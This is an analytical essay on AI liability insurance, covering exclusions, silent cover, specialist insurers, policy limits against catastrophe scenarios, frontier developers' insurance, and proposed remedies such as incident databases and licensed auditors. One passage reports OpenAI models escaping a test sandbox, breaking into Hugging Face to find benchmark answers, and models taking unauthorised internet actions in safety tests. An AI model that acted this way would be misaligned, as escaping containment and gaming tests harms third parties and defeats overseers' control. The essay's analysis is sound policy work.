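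An insurer with permission to exclude AI may never do so. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it, and RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted Verisk's wording. CSIS reproduces a Geneva Association table that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one policy to cover each loss. If exactly one kind of policy covered each risk, the table would still show 98 exclusions. However, some AI risks in the table are excluded from all eight kinds of insurance.

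Sharkey and Abraham think that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, partly because policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability. This "silent" cover helps compensate victims but doesn't help prevent harm. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover that nobody has priced. AIUC sells insurance written specifically for AI, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

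Insurers in effect sell silent cover at a flat premium, so a firm that pays staff to check its AI's work gets no discount. The firm also can't be sure that a silent policy will pay. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. A firm that expects a dispute like this has more reason to be careful than one with guaranteed cover, so silent cover probably causes less moral hazard than explicit cover at a flat premium would.

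Exclusions remove the moral hazard, because a firm that can afford its losses has to bear them itself. CSIS objects to exclusions mainly because they could slow the adoption of AI, which is a separate question from whether exclusions make AI safer. The danger comes from firms that can't afford their losses and carry on without cover. Their victims go unpaid, and no insurer checks their work.

### What specialist insurers ask for

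Most insurers know very little about how their customers use AI. In a mid-2025 survey, people in the Lloyd's market said they could not always tell whether a customer used AI at all. Specialist insurers try to find out before they set a price.

AIUC requires certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers the safety and reliability of AI agents. Outside evaluators repeat the tests every quarter, a big improvement on the yearly questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on. ElevenLabs, which makes speech-generation software, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

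Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system does worse. Suppose a lender uses AI to screen mortgage applications and the policy sets the limit at 2 percent errors. If the rate rises to 3 percent, the policy pays for the resulting losses. The insurer can measure the error rate directly, so it doesn't need to judge the lender's culture or the character of its managers. This is about as close as AI insurance comes to a risk measure as simple as the age of a fuel tank, but it works only for mistakes that happen often enough for the insurer to measure their rate.

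Armilla sells cover for poor performance and false statements by AI systems, and for breaches of regulations. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, covers medium and large businesses against lawsuits over their use of generative AI and compiles data on such lawsuits. Among established insurers, Beazley requires customers to explain how they govern their use of AI before it will cover them. AXA XL covers companies that build or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. This makes sense because an underwriter can examine how a customer trained and tested its own model, but can't do the same for a model the customer rents.

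For a small business, this kind of insurance could well improve safety. Suppose a start-up with $4 million sells a customer-service agent that has a 5 percent chance each year of leaking private data and causing $10 million of claims. A filter costing $150,000 a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the start-up could lose only its $4 million, so the filter would save it an average of $100,000 a year and wouldn't be worth buying. If the start-up had to carry $10 million of cover and the premium reflected its risk, the filter would save it $250,000 a year.

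Large companies routinely refuse to work with suppliers that lack insurance, so the law doesn't have to require it. A start-up may therefore pass an insurer's tests to win a contract, even if the discount on its premium is small. More than two-thirds of the businesses that the Geneva Association surveyed said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for AI cover, although their answers didn't commit them to buying it.

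The available data may lead insurers to focus on the wrong dangers. Hinton reports that 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in the database RAND examined concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. In a separate database of 713 public incidents, 84 percent involved misinformation or deepfakes. Insurers that relied on these records would press their customers about copyright and deepfakes, but would learn little about the risk of an AI system helping someone make a weapon.

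### Policy limits and the size of a catastrophe

AIUC's catastrophe scenario involves about $100 billion of direct damage. The table compares that sum with the cover that insurers sell or that experts have thought possible. The last column uses the earlier example of a firm that could halve a 1 percent yearly chance of a $200 billion accident by spending $300 million a year. It shows how much the firm's premium would fall if it spent the money, assuming the premium equals the insurer's expected payments.

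| Cover for one company | Limit | Share of $100 billion | Fall in yearly premium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Armilla's maximum | $25 million | 0.025% | $125,000 |
| AIUC's maximum | $50 million | 0.05% | $250,000 |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.3% | $1.5 million |
| Trout's estimate of the most one company could buy | $20 billion | 20% | $100 million |

The damage in AIUC's own scenario is 2,000 times its maximum payout. None of these policies would return to the firm as much as the precautions cost, and the two that specialists sell would return less than a thousandth of that cost.

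The limits are low partly because a flaw in one popular model could lead many customers to claim at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. RAND's report adds a risk that testing would not reveal, a "legal shock" in which a court ruling makes a common practice unlawful and exposes every firm that followed it.

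*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. A $5 billion policy would be 100 times larger than AIUC's current maximum but would cover only a twentieth of the damage in the scenario.

### What frontier developers carry

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers that companies own to cover their own risks. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

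A captive gives a developer little new reason to be careful. If a developer puts $1 billion into a captive and an accident uses up the money, the developer's owners lose $1 billion, just as they would without the captive. A captive might make managers estimate their risks more formally, and it can buy reinsurance from outsiders who ask about those risks. But the developer owns the captive and can overrule it, so the captive can't enforce a safety code by threatening to refuse cover.

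In its October 2026 prospectus, issued before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also said its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

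These warnings match what Trout heard from insurers, but companies fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so past losses are better evidence. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated books it had used in training. The settlement was 30 times the largest policy AIUC sells, but only 1.5 percent of the damage in AIUC's scenario.

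The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit. CSIS says the leading developers indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, but cap most other liability in their standard contracts at about a year's fees. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $2 million a year and owes its patients $50 million because a model gave bad medical advice. With that cap, the hospital could recover at most $2 million from the developer. The patients never signed the contract, so they might sue the developer directly. Where they don't, the developer has much less reason to prevent bad medical advice than to avoid copyright claims.

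Anthropic could pay for some disasters without insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion, more than the direct damage in AIUC's scenario. But Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so victims might have to compete with other creditors. Even so, the judgment-proof argument for compulsory insurance is weaker for a $100 billion disaster than it was when Anthropic was a small start-up. The argument is as strong as ever for damage in the trillions, but no insurer could cover the shortfall.

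Anthropic is also so large that the policies now on sale would barely affect its decisions. The highest price insurers quoted Trout for catastrophic cover was 10 percent of the limit, at which a $50 million policy would cost $5 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so it takes in $5 million about every 40 minutes.

### Whether an insurer has changed a frontier model

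CSIS's long survey of the market gives no example of a frontier developer changing a model, a safeguard or a release because an insurer required it. This could have happened privately, since developers and insurers don't usually publish their negotiations. But developers have publicly restricted their own work several times in 2026, and they gave reasons other than insurers' requirements.

In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to approved users because it judged the model's ability to find software flaws too dangerous for general release. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in November the company delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Its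 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment.

Anthropic's legal form may also matter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct. Mowshowitz is sceptical, and thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Either way, a premium of a few million dollars does not decide how Anthropic weighs profit against safety.

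Restricting access to Mythos also made its risks harder to insure. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models, because releases were limited and public tests had become too easy for the best models. An insurer that charges more when it is unsure of the risk could therefore penalise a developer for withholding a dangerous model from the public, unless the developer let the insurer's engineers examine the model.

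The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a near miss that a good insurer would study. OpenAI was testing models on a hacking benchmark with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

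The insurance response that CSIS describes is an exclusion for AI agents, which Verisk was drafting. Verisk had confirmed this 11 days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, so the exclusion can't have been a reaction to the admission. It would protect insurers from similar claims without making the next test any safer. An insurer with $2 billion at stake might instead have sent engineers to see how OpenAI isolated its test computers.

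There is better evidence about the businesses that use AI, but it still doesn't document an improvement. ElevenLabs had to meet AIUC's standard to get its policy, but this doesn't show that the company changed anything to meet it. As with boilers, the insurer may have accepted a customer that was already safe. Kalinich told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that insurance "incentivizes behavioral changes", but he works for a company that makes its money arranging insurance.

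AIUC's quarterly tests could show whether insurance has changed its own customers' behaviour. Suppose an agent revealed private data in 8 of 200 tests when its maker first applied for cover, and in 1 of 200 after the maker added a filter to qualify. Published with the insurer's demand and the date of the change, these results would be far stronger evidence than a certificate. Results for similar companies that hadn't applied would strengthen the evidence further.

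Even a well-supervised customer that rents a model can usually only limit what an agent may do, filter the answers, or have a person approve large payments. It can't retrain the model or improve the developer's security. Insurers could put some indirect pressure on developers by favouring particular models. If 10,000 businesses paid an average of $50,000 a year for AI cover, a 10 percent discount for using a model that had passed certain tests would save them up to $50 million a year. That might get a developer's attention, but insurers would choose tests that predicted their own claims, such as those for false answers and leaked data.

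### Four proposed remedies

In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen blames the retreat mainly on insurers' inability to see what their customers are doing. His first remedy is a national database of AI incidents, run by NIST, the government's standards agency. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, with their names removed and some protection from punishment. The model is NASA's aviation reporting system, which has run since 1976 and receives tens of thousands of reports a year. A new law would require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and could prevent those reports from being used in court.

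The database would address a failure that did great damage in cyber insurance, where lawyers discouraged investigators from writing anything down. Allen argues that AI incident reports can circulate more freely than reports of software flaws, because an attacker learns nothing useful from reading that a chatbot invented a medical code. That is true of most business mistakes, but the details of the Hugging Face breach included a way out of a test environment, which an attacker could use. The database would therefore need tighter secrecy for the incidents most relevant to catastrophe.

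He also wants state and federal officials to decide how broad AI exclusions should be and to map the resulting gaps in cover. Insurers would have a deadline to state whether each kind of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's required for cyber risks from 2019. Ending silent cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI, would let insurers charge for AI risk and so reward careful customers, though some insurers would exclude it instead.

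The third remedy is a layered government backstop like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, postponed until there is enough data to design it. Allen cites a July 2026 report in which AIUC and others suggest roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a pool of $20 billion, the government would bear almost $80 billion of the losses in the $100 billion scenario. Unlike the American nuclear scheme, an AI pool would have to charge riskier members more to give them a reason to take care.

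Finally, Allen proposes that the government license independent verification organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers could rely on their findings. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, also paid for the paper. Weil objects that developers would shop for lenient auditors. Allen replies that the government would license the auditors, that state bills would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer using their findings would still have its own money at risk.

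An insurer has less money at risk if certification protects the developer from lawsuits. Under a bill before the Ohio legislature, a court would presume that a certified company was not liable for the kinds of harm the auditor had checked for. A victim could overcome that presumption only with strong evidence that the company had committed deliberate misconduct, misled the auditor, or hidden dangers found later. A careless developer would usually owe nothing, so its insurer would have little reason to reward care. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which starts in July 2027, gives certification weight as evidence but does not go as far as Ohio's bill.

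### Laws that require cover

CSIS reviewed AI law in the United States, Europe and China and found no law in force that requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, has called for governments to require this insurance, as they do for nuclear plant operators. Illinois and New York instead require frontier developers to have outside audits, and Illinois also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

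The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although a revised EU law on defective products now treats software as a product. China's government issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other favoured technologies, but its aim is to speed up their adoption. The state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted cover for claims that AI-generated content infringes copyright or harms someone's reputation.

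Older insurance mandates apply to some uses of AI. California requires companies testing driverless cars on public roads to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. That is enough for most crashes, and car insurers have a century of claims to help them set prices.
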